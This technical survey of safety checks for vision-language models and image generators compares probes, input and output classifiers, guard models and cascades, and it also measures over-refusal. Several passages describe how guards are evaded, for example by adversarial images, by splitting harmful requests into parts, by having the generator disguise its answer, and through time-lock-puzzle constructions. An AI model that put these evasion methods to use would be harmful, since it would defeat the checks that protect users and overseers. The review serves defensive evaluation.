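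To stop the image from being a clue, the researchers paired each of 198 photographs from MOSSBench with one harmless and one harmful request. But the harmful requests had a different style, so a probe could still tell them apart by their wording. A probe on Qwen3-VL that received a uniform grey canvas instead of the photograph had an AUROC of 0.9645, higher than the 0.9390 of a probe that received the photograph. Obvious danger words don't explain this result, because the grey-canvas probe scored 0.976 on the pairs that contained none of 80 such words.

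*VLSBench* (2024) had already documented a related flaw, in which the text of a test case repeats the risk shown in its image. For example, a question about a gun might accompany a picture of one.

Sometimes the shortcut is the size of the image rather than anything it shows. In MSSBench's chat questions, the safe photographs come from a standard research collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tend to be larger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that labelling an image unsafe whenever one side was longer than 640 pixels gave the right label 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

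A shortcut in a benchmark doesn't prove that a given model uses it. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs of images matched for file size, on which the size rule fell to 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on these pairs, and the other six commercial models stayed within about six points of their earlier scores. These models were evidently judging something other than file size, which could not be determined from their original scores.

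The two audits disagree about VSCBench. Barrios and Barrios looked for clues in the image files and the request that would give away the answer, and report no leak. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the visible scene alone is enough to tell the answer, and it largely is, because VSCBench uses the same request with safe and unsafe scenes. VSCBench is therefore a reasonable test of whether a check recognises a dangerous scene, but a poor test of whether it combines the scene with the user's intention.

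HoliSafe has the opposite weakness. Barrios and Barrios examined its cases in which the image and the request each look harmless alone. With the image removed, the best model still had an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of fourteen models ranked the cases better without the image than with it. The router-score detector described earlier, built by Yang, Ding and colleagues, let through only 2% of HoliSafe's joint-harm requests, but it may have recognised many of them from the wording.

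Guard models can pick up shortcuts too. *Omni-UBench* (2026) replaced the harmful parts of test inputs with meaningless content and reran several guards. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general model acting as a guard, still flagged 87% of the inputs on average, and MultiGuard, a dedicated guard, flagged 77%.

### A test that needs both inputs

The spoiled-food example suggests a better test. Cross two photographs with two requests, so that only one of the four combinations is harmful:

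| | "Describe this dish" | "How do I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

A good check gives the harmful combination the highest score of the four. A check that reads only the image has to give both requests about the spoiled food the same score. At best, the two tie for first, and breaking the tie at random puts the harmful one first half the time. A check that reads only the words likewise has to give both requests to serve the food the same score. So no check that uses only one input can rank the harmful combination first in more than 50% of groups.

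AUROC penalizes a one-input check less. The best such check scores the harmful case above two of the three harmless ones and ties with the third. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. A check that ignores the photograph could therefore have a fairly high AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues built 600 such groups from MSSBench. Each group has a safe scene, a hazardous scene, a request for an action that is dangerous only in the hazardous scene, and a request to describe the picture. They fitted linear probes to the final prompt token and counted how often the probes ranked the harmful case first.

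| What the probe reads | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, middle layer | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| Request only, middle layer | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Both, encoded separately, middle layer | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| Both, encoded together, middle layer | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Both, encoded separately, last layer tested | 85.9% | 80.3% |
| Both, encoded together, last layer tested | 83.1% | 55.6% |

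For the separate encodings, the researchers ran the model once with the photograph and a placeholder request, and once with a grey canvas and the real request. They then joined the two hidden states into one vector. The photograph and the request never interacted inside the model, yet the probe lost only 2.8 points on Qwen3-VL and 7.1 on SmolVLM2 at the middle layer. Removing one input altogether lowered the score by more than 40 points, so access to both inputs mattered much more than where they were combined.

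An input classifier that receives the image and text together has no fundamental disadvantage compared with a probe inside the generator. Probing a later layer of the generator is not necessarily better than probing an earlier one. At the last layer tested in SmolVLM2, the joint probe scored barely above 50%, the limit for a single input, perhaps because the model's late layers are mostly used to predict the next word.

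This result may not generalize, for two reasons. Even the separate encodings came from a middle layer of a full vision-language model, so a small classifier with a cheap encoder might do much worse. The test also covers only the simplest kind of joint harm, in which a dangerous scene and an intention to act add up.

A linear probe on separate encodings of an image and a text can't distinguish some dangerous combinations from harmless ones. Take photographs of bleach and ammonia, with the questions "Can I mix this with bleach?" and "Can I mix this with ammonia?" Mixing the two chemicals produces toxic gas, so each photograph is dangerous with one question and not with the other. The probe scores each combination by adding an image score to a text score. The two dangerous combinations use each photograph and each question once, and so do the two harmless ones, so both pairs have the same total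 score. The probe therefore can't score both dangerous combinations above both harmless ones. To tell them apart, a check would need either a state in which the model has already combined the inputs or a classifier that does more than add.

The descriptions in the test also came from only eight templates, so the probes may have partly learned the templates' wording. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the generator's behaviour. Its benchmark has 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 variants that change the evidence that safety depends on, and it tests whether the model's response changes accordingly.

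### Moving a check to new data

A probe may find information in one dataset that doesn't help it in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with probes at the image positions, because the request had added little on the public benchmarks. Their results therefore show how well a check on the image generalises, and the joint probes in the four-way test may behave differently.

New photographs alone greatly reduced the share of harmful cases that a probe on Qwen3-VL caught. MSSBench uses each photograph with several requests, so when the researchers split the data by request, 58.5% of the records shared an image across the training and test sets. The probe caught 88.0% of harmful cases with that split, but 29.9% when no image appeared in both sets.

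The probes did worse on a different benchmark. When trained on MSSBench and tested on VSCBench with their original thresholds, they blocked 55% to 79% of harmless cases instead of the intended 5%. Raising the threshold can fix this only if harmful cases still generally score higher than harmless ones.

Suppose a check blocks any case that scores above a threshold of 0.5. On one new dataset, two harmful cases score 1.4 and 1.2 and two harmless ones score 0.8 and 0.6. The check blocks all four, but a threshold of 1.0 would block only the harmful ones. On another dataset, the harmful cases score 0.6 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.8 and 0.2. Any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also blocks the harmless case at 0.8. Moving the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change which cases score higher.

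The transferred probes mostly had the second problem. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67 across both models and both directions of transfer. After the researchers reset the thresholds using harmless examples from the new benchmark, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, but average recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 5% for blocking 5% of all requests at random. Probes trained on the same benchmark they were tested on caught 30% to 41% on new images, so a developer entering a new domain needs training examples from it as well as a new threshold.

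*False Sense of Security* (2025), a text-only study, found the same weakness. Its probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using a second check to catch what the probe missed. They ran the same vision-language model again with an instruction to assess safety and fitted another probe to that run. The table shows recall, with the false positive rate in brackets, for SmolVLM2 on new images.

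| Arrangement | VSCBench | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| First probe alone | 34.9% (2.4%) | 40.3% (6.7%) |
| Safety run alone | 10.1% (5.4%) | 26.0% (3.3%) |
| Block if both flag the request | 4.2% (0.0%) | 16.9% (0.0%) |
| Block if either flags it | 20.6% (3.6%) | 23.4% (1.1%) |

Blocking when either check flags a problem would normally raise recall. Here, recall fell below that of the first probe alone, because the researchers made the thresholds stricter to keep the combined false positive rate within 5%. Of all the options tested on Qwen3-VL, including the cascades, the safety run alone worked best, with recall of 52.9% on VSCBench and 55.8% on MSSBench.

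The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cascades. Requiring both checks to agree produced no false positives, so the thresholds for that arrangement could have been looser. The second check was also the same model with a different instruction. A separately trained guard model might have caught cases that both checks missed.

### When the generator has the information but doesn't use it

The generator always receives both inputs, but its answer may not reflect what they imply together. Barrios and Barrios give the example of a user who asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. In one picture the camera is above a rail yard, and in the other the user is standing on the track. Two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, rated the second scene as riskier when asked to classify it. When asked only the user's question, both explained camera settings without mentioning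 the track.

The same thing happened across 150 pairs of scenes. Each model's risk score was higher for the unsafe scene than for the safe one in at least 92% of pairs. But Qwen3.5-2B's ordinary answers warned of a risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B's did so for about a quarter of each.

Part of the gap comes from the instructions, since the models gave their scores only when told to judge safety. This is a reason to check safety separately, with a guard model or a second run of the generator, rather than rely on the generator to do so unprompted. Barrios and Barrios tested answers from only these two models, so larger ones may do better.

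In this case a better threshold helps, because the models mostly rank the scenes correctly. Qwen3.5-2B labelled 69.8% of all MSSBench chat cases correctly at its default threshold, and the best single threshold would have raised this to 79.0%.

### Prompts and pictures in image generation

For image generators, the corresponding choice is between checking the prompt and checking the picture. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that prompt filters worked better, even though only output filters have the picture itself. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a set of 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories, generated two images for each, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one image showed the intended harm. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded with each filter in place.

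| Filter | All categories | Explicit sexual content | Weapons and conflict | Blood | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 |
| Prompt: keyword list | 11.9 | 2.1 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Prompt: text classifier | 24.7 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 26.1 | 62.7 |
| Image: sexual content detector | 66.2 | 17.2 | 81.6 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Image: Q16 | 51.0 | 83.4 | 36.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
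| All four | 8.9 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

The paper gives 17.0% as the text classifier's overall figure, but the classifier's results for the 14 categories average 24.7%. With either figure, both prompt filters stopped far more than either image filter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk is generally easier to identify in a prompt, where a few words tend to express it, than in an image, where it can take many visual forms.

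Much of the difference comes from the choice of filters, though. One image filter detects sexual content and almost nothing else. Q16 covers violence and disturbing scenes but misses most sexual images, and neither was designed to detect logos or copyrighted characters. Averaging over 14 categories penalises narrow filters like these. Image filters came much closer to the text classifier in the categories they cover, and Q16 did better than it on bloody images, letting through 18.0% of the prompts compared with 26.1%.

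Better image checks also exist. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of risky images different detectors recognised. The sexual content detector recognised 17.1% on average and Q16 47.9%. Six general vision-language models that received only written definitions of the categories recognised between 59.3% and 76.1%. One small model reached 91.8% when given a list of the harmful details to look for in each image, but a filter in a real product wouldn't have that information.

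A newer guard is not necessarily better. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 at detecting weapons in images, so it missed nearly all of them. No guard tested scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, where the harm often depends on the caption and picture together.

The prompt filters had several advantages in this test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built the keyword list from the benchmark's own prompts, including the names of the politicians, brands and cartoon characters in them. They also had a language model rewrite the prompts to make the risky content explicit, which helps any filter that reads text. When both images for a prompt were harmful, an image filter had to catch both, while a prompt filter needed only one correct decision.

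The researchers also didn't report how many harmless prompts each filter would block. The keyword list includes "cash", "smoke" and "power", so it would probably block many ordinary requests.

Prompt filters lose their lead when prompts contain fewer surface cues of harm. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests prompts whose harm is specific to a culture, and which have fewer such cues than its control prompts. Its prompt filter passed 98.9% of them. The image filters built into five generators did at least as well, passing between 95.0% and 98.9%, but hardly any filter of either kind was much use. A stronger output check can also reverse the result in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, described earlier, the check on the finished picture caught more of the rule-breaking images than the check on the prompt.

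## How hard each check is to evade

A user who wants to evade an input classifier controls everything it receives, both the prompt and the image. The same user can influence the answer only through the generator, so an output filter should be harder to evade.

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) measured this difference on Meta's first guard model for images, which can judge either the user's prompt or the generator's answer. They assumed a powerful attacker who has the guard's weights and knows the harmful answer in advance. Software altered the image or the text to make the guard as likely as possible to label the case "safe". The table shows the percentage of harmful cases that the guard labelled safe. The image tests and the text tests each used 100 conversations.

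| What the attacker changed | Guard judges the prompt | Guard judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (conversations with images) | 21% | 6% |
| The image, slightly | 70% | 22% |
| The image, without limit | 82% | 27% |
| Nothing (text-only conversations) | 4% | 16% |
| The user's text | 72% | 30% |
| The generator's answer | – | 75% |

On text, the guard missed more harmful cases when it judged the answer than when it judged the prompt, but only when nobody was attacking it. In the last row, where the attacker could alter the answer itself, the guard failed about as often as it did on prompts. Judging the answer helps because a real attacker would have to make the generator write the altered text, which is much harder than typing it into a prompt.

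Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard relied mainly on the answer and largely ignored the prompt.

### Newer guards and the generator's refusals

Newer multimodal guards can still be evaded. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which covers both general risks and risks specific to Korean culture, reports that GuardReasoner-VL, OmniGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Content Safety gave only partial protection against its adversarial prompts. It tests inputs only, so it can't show whether these guards would do better on answers. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a toolbox for testing multimodal defences, includes only three defences that work on the output, compared with ten that work on the input.

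Attackers can also make a guard block harmless images. Somebody could post an altered picture online so that a service blocks other people's requests about it, although Chi and colleagues saw little use in such an attack. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), guards flagged at most 0.2% of harmless images before any attack. One attack raised this to 45–59% on realistic requests it had not been tuned for.

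The generator's own refusals weaken under attack too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares responses to the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Across eleven hazards, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% (violent crimes) to 20.31% (sexual content) without jailbreaks, and from 14.78% to 22.66% with them. A low rate on plain requests was therefore a poor predictor of the rate under attack.

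For at least one hazard, the jailbreaks slightly reduced unsafe responses, possibly because some models couldn't decode the disguised request. More capable models can decode it and will answer unless their safety training covers the disguised form.

A separate guard model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards on text alone and found that only one, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, substantially reduced attack success, from 74% to 3%. With an added instruction that primed the generator to refuse, attack success was 75%.

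### Why judging answers alone fell short

The most thorough test of separate checks covers only text and only one subject, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on data generated from a set of written rules, or constitution. The first version combined an input classifier with an output filter that read only the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

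*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless to the input classifier. They could also have the generator disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Llama Guard 3 Vision resisted attacks on the prompt because it mostly ignored the prompt, but a filter that ignores the prompt may miss answers disguised in this way.

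These attacks also make the generator less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but two of these attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker would often get a worse answer, though the difference between the two scores suggests that other disguises might lower the score less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both checks with an exchange classifier. It evaluates the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the generator produces it, each time with the conversation so far as context.

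They tested it by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two later systems. Its compute figures are relative to the first system, and the last column shows how much real traffic each system would refuse.

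| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

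The exchange classifier cut the rate of successful attacks by 53% but used 50% more computation. The testers found only one strategy that worked on all eight questions, and finding it took 100 hours. They had found four such strategies against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each.

The percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only two could be luck. The exchange classifier was also larger than the output filter it replaced, so some of the improvement may come from its size rather than its access to the request.

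### Putting a probe first

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger classifier. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities stayed about the same. None of the paid testers found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

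The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which has to score unfinished answers even though its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with two changes to the training. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. They then weight the training error at each position by applying OutGuard's exponential token-weighting formula to the averaged scores. If three positions have averages of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. Training therefore concentrates on the position with the high score and largely ignores the harmless opening.

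If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange as well. The system then uses a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is probably because the probe uses the generator's internal representation of the request, and an attacker who disguises a request to get it past the classifier must still leave it clear enough for the generator to answer.

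Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions. The result is strong, but it doesn't show that the probe made the cascade harder to evade, because the same number of attempts at the earlier cascade's rate would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities. The reduction in compute is much better established.

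Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's final answer more easily than its internal representations. But *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a text-only study of defences that read hidden states, cites earlier work in which attackers got past leading defences by searching for inputs that produced both a harmful answer and harmless-looking hidden states. The attackers used gradients, which normally requires access to the model's weights, so the threat is greater for open-weight models than for models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

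Nobody has published a comparable test of an exchange classifier for images. Such a classifier would have to take the user's image as input, so an attacker could target it directly through the image, an approach that worked well against Llama Guard 3 Vision. Chi and colleagues recommend judging both the prompt and the answer, and adding a text-only check alongside the one that reads images. Determined users can also get past the safeguards on recent image generators. About 1% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts still produced an unsafe picture in ChatGPT Images 2.5.

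### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Most guards are smaller than the generator they protect, so an attacker might find a request that the generator can decode but the guard can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some generators no prompt filter can prevent this.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the generator and has no access to its weights. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some generator has a set of harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open. If a puzzle takes an hour to open, a filter that runs for one minute can't read the message, but a generator that runs for two hours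 can.

Two further theorems cover filters with any realistic amount of computing power. They assume that the generator helps the attacker, through either a shared secret or a public encryption key. They need only the basic assumptions behind ordinary encryption, rather than time-lock puzzles.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, including those with more computing power than the generator. The limit applies when the harm in an answer is extremely hard to recognise. They note that building an output filter is trivial when the harm is easy to recognise, as in a picture of graphic violence. The theorems don't cover probes, because probes read the generator's hidden states, but this doesn't prove that probes work.

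### Whether the assumptions still hold

AI systems overturned some long-standing assumptions about hard problems in autumn 2026, but no published result undermines the theorem. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm doesn't extend to hard problems in general, and that Ball and colleagues don't rely on the hypothesis.

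Their main proof uses a puzzle based on the product of two large prime numbers, as in RSA encryption. A large quantum computer could open the puzzle early by factoring the product quickly. Newer puzzles use lattice problems instead. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. The attack needs far too much computing power to run, and other results in the same work strengthened the case for lattices without that structure.

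Some uncertainty remains because governments have not described a discovery that may weaken encryption. A British official called it valid and said that it affects algorithms in current use, but declined to name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and their guidance still suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap. Even if the RSA puzzle failed, the theorem might still hold with another time-lock puzzle, since Ball and colleagues also consider a proof from such puzzles in general.

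The theorem shows that a vulnerable generator can exist, which rules out a general guarantee for weaker filters. It gives no success rate for attacks on any existing guard, so it is compatible with Anthropic's cascade stopping nearly every attempt on a real model. The generator in the proof searches prompts for a hidden puzzle and follows whatever instruction it finds inside. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses still deserve attention because one in Ethereum's smart contracts let a thief steal more than $60 million in 2016.

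### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

Many papers test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tailored attacks to each of 12 text-only defences. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Of the four defences that were separate classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%. In those tests, the attacker received the classifier's score after each attempt, which a commercial product would normally hide.

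Fixed lists of attacks mislead partly because developers often train their defences on similar attacks, so a good result may only show that the defence recognises familiar wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a text-only study of guard models, found that detection fell to 24% on new prompts with the same malicious intent.

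Attackers can also keep trying. If a check stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures, although a service that suspends accounts after repeated violations gives them fewer chances.

Even a tailored attack shows only the minimum weakness of a defence, because another attack may succeed more often. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured rates of up to 50% for a group of defences that includes MetaSecAlign, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it with a different attack. People can also find weaknesses that software misses.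 On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time.

Published evasion rates are hard to compare across guards. The 70% failure rate for Llama Guard 3 Vision came from an attacker who had the guard's weights and tailored each image to it. A newer guard that misses 5% of a fixed list of test inputs could be just as easy to evade. A developer choosing between the two would need to have the same skilled testers attack both.

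## False positives

A developer can make almost any check harder to evade by lowering its threshold, but the check then blocks more harmless requests. Most products receive few harmful requests, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a check has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the check catches 95. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

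With a false positive rate of 0.05%, wrong blocks fall to about 500, and roughly one block in six is correct. Anthropic's cascade with a probe refuses about 0.05% of real traffic. Perfect recall would catch only five more harmful requests, although a developer may care more about those five than about thousands of wrong blocks.

The general formula for precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is:

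precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. AUROC doesn't depend on π, so it can't show how many harmless requests a product will block.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, reports that an ensemble of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of the single detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

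A developer can also raise π by checking fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking mainly at high-stakes moments, such as before a large bank transfer, when a false alarm may require only a phone call. An image editor could apply its strictest check only to edits of photographs of real people.

### How false positives add up

If any of three checks can block a request, a harmless request has to pass all three. If each check has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. In the example above, that would be about 29,700 wrong blocks instead of 10,000.

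If three checks each have a 1% false positive rate, their combined rate would be 1% if they all made mistakes on the same requests and 3% if their mistakes never overlapped. If their errors were independent, the developer would have to hold each check to about 0.33% to keep the combined rate near 1%, which usually lowers each check's recall.

### What chat refusals added to OpenAI's image checks

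Developers rarely publish how much each layer of a product adds to both safety and over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) does so for the image generator built into GPT-4o, which had three layers: the chat model could refuse to start generating an image, classifiers could block the prompt, and further checks could block the finished image.

OpenAI first tested the system with only prompt and output blocking. On conversations written by outside red teamers, it scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe results and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first score to 0.971 but lowered the second to 0.856. The table shows these results as error rates (1 minus the score) and includes two other test sets.

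| Test set | Unsafe, blocking only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Over-refused, blocking only | Over-refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red-team set, unsafe results fell by 1.6 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 8.5 points, or 5.3 points for each one-point fall in unsafe results. The tradeoff was worse on the automated set, where unsafe results fell by 0.6 points and over-refusal rose by 6.9. On the prompts reflecting real use, both changes were only 0.3 points.

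The number of false positives from the extra layer therefore depended heavily on the requests. Red-team sets contain many requests close to the policy boundary, where mistakes are most likely. The third set consists of text prompts from several safety categories, so it isn't a sample of all traffic either. Its unsafe rate was higher than that of the red-team sets, and the card doesn't explain why.

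In the human red-team set, chat refusals had the largest effect on violent, abusive or hateful images, cutting unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raising over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic images, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI allows violence in many artistic and fictional images, and says that graphic violence is difficult to separate from creative, educational or documentary uses.

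OpenAI didn't report the chat model's refusals alone, and adding any layer that can block tends to reduce unsafe results and increase over-refusal. These results therefore don't show that the chat model judged requests worse than the classifiers did. A fairer test would loosen the other checks when adding the chat model's refusals, so that the over-refusal rate stayed the same, and then compare unsafe results.

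Later system cards don't repeat the comparison. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives both kinds of error by category, but only for the output stage. Over-refusal ranged from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm, where the system also caught the highest share of unsafe content (99.7%). OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives the recall of the prompt and image checks but no over-refusal rate.

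The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no over-refusal rate either, but it reports that GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst blocked 21.9% of the difficult test prompts, down from 23.1% with the previous system, and showed safe images for 77.0%, up from 75.2%. OpenAI found no significant change in unsafe images shown, so the system apparently became more permissive without becoming less safe on this test.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

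The false positive rate also depends on which harmless requests a test includes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested two text-only guard models on 100 harmful requests, 100 ordinary harmless ones, and 100 harmless ones chosen because they resemble harmful requests.

| Text-only guard | Harmful, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked | Difficult harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 |
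| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 |

WildGuard blocked all the harmful requests but also most of the difficult harmless ones, so a developer who looked only at the harmful requests would choose it and miss its false positives. The same problem arises in multimodal systems. In another of the study's tests, the defence with the best safety results on Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

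*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. Across several older generators and categories of harm, the systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

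Li and colleagues used a smaller version of this set to test their check on unfinished images. After they adapted the check with 200 of the prompts, it wrongly blocked 5.27% of the other 1,600 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This was the lowest rate of the seven methods compared, but false positives remained a problem, especially on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### How bad a harmful answer has to be to justify the refusals

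Refusals can change for reasons unrelated to the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same text requests with and without a blank image, using no separate guard. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model refused and the percentage of harmful requests it answered harmfully. Borderline requests are harmless but touch on sensitive subjects.

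| Model | Neutral, refused: no image → blank image | Borderline, refused: no image → blank image | Harmful answers: no image → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Three of the four models refused borderline requests much more often, although the image contained nothing relevant. Telling them to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. But three open models showed no clear increase in refusals, and one of them, Pixtral 12B, gave harmful answers more often with the blank image (81% compared with 48%).

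Zhang, Feng and colleagues also give a formula for deciding whether such a change is worthwhile:

k = [(1 − π) / π] × (increase in wrong refusals / decrease in harmful answers)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the change raised the rate of wrong refusals by 51 percentage points and lowered the rate of harmful answers by 18, a ratio of 2.8. If 1 in 100 sensitive requests were harmful, it would add 99 × 2.8, or about 280, wrong refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The change would then be worthwhile only if one harmful answer were more than about 280 times as bad as one wrong refusal.

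The same calculation gives a k of about 530 for chat refusals on OpenAI's human red-team set and about 100 on the prompts reflecting real use. This assumes that OpenAI measured unsafe results among harmful requests and over-refusal among harmless ones, which is unclear from its card.

A value of 530 could easily be acceptable when the harm is help with a biological weapon but excessive when it is cartoon blood. A developer therefore needs different thresholds for different harms, even within one check.

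### Placement, threshold and training

The blank-image test changed how strict the generator was without moving the decision to another component. A text-only example from Anthropic shows how much retraining can achieve without moving the check. Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier deliberately set to block almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, created new training data and retrained the classifier.

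In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered the classifier about 85% less often after the update. The company says the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but does not report its recall. The drop could therefore come partly from a looser boundary and partly from better separation of harmless and harmful requests.

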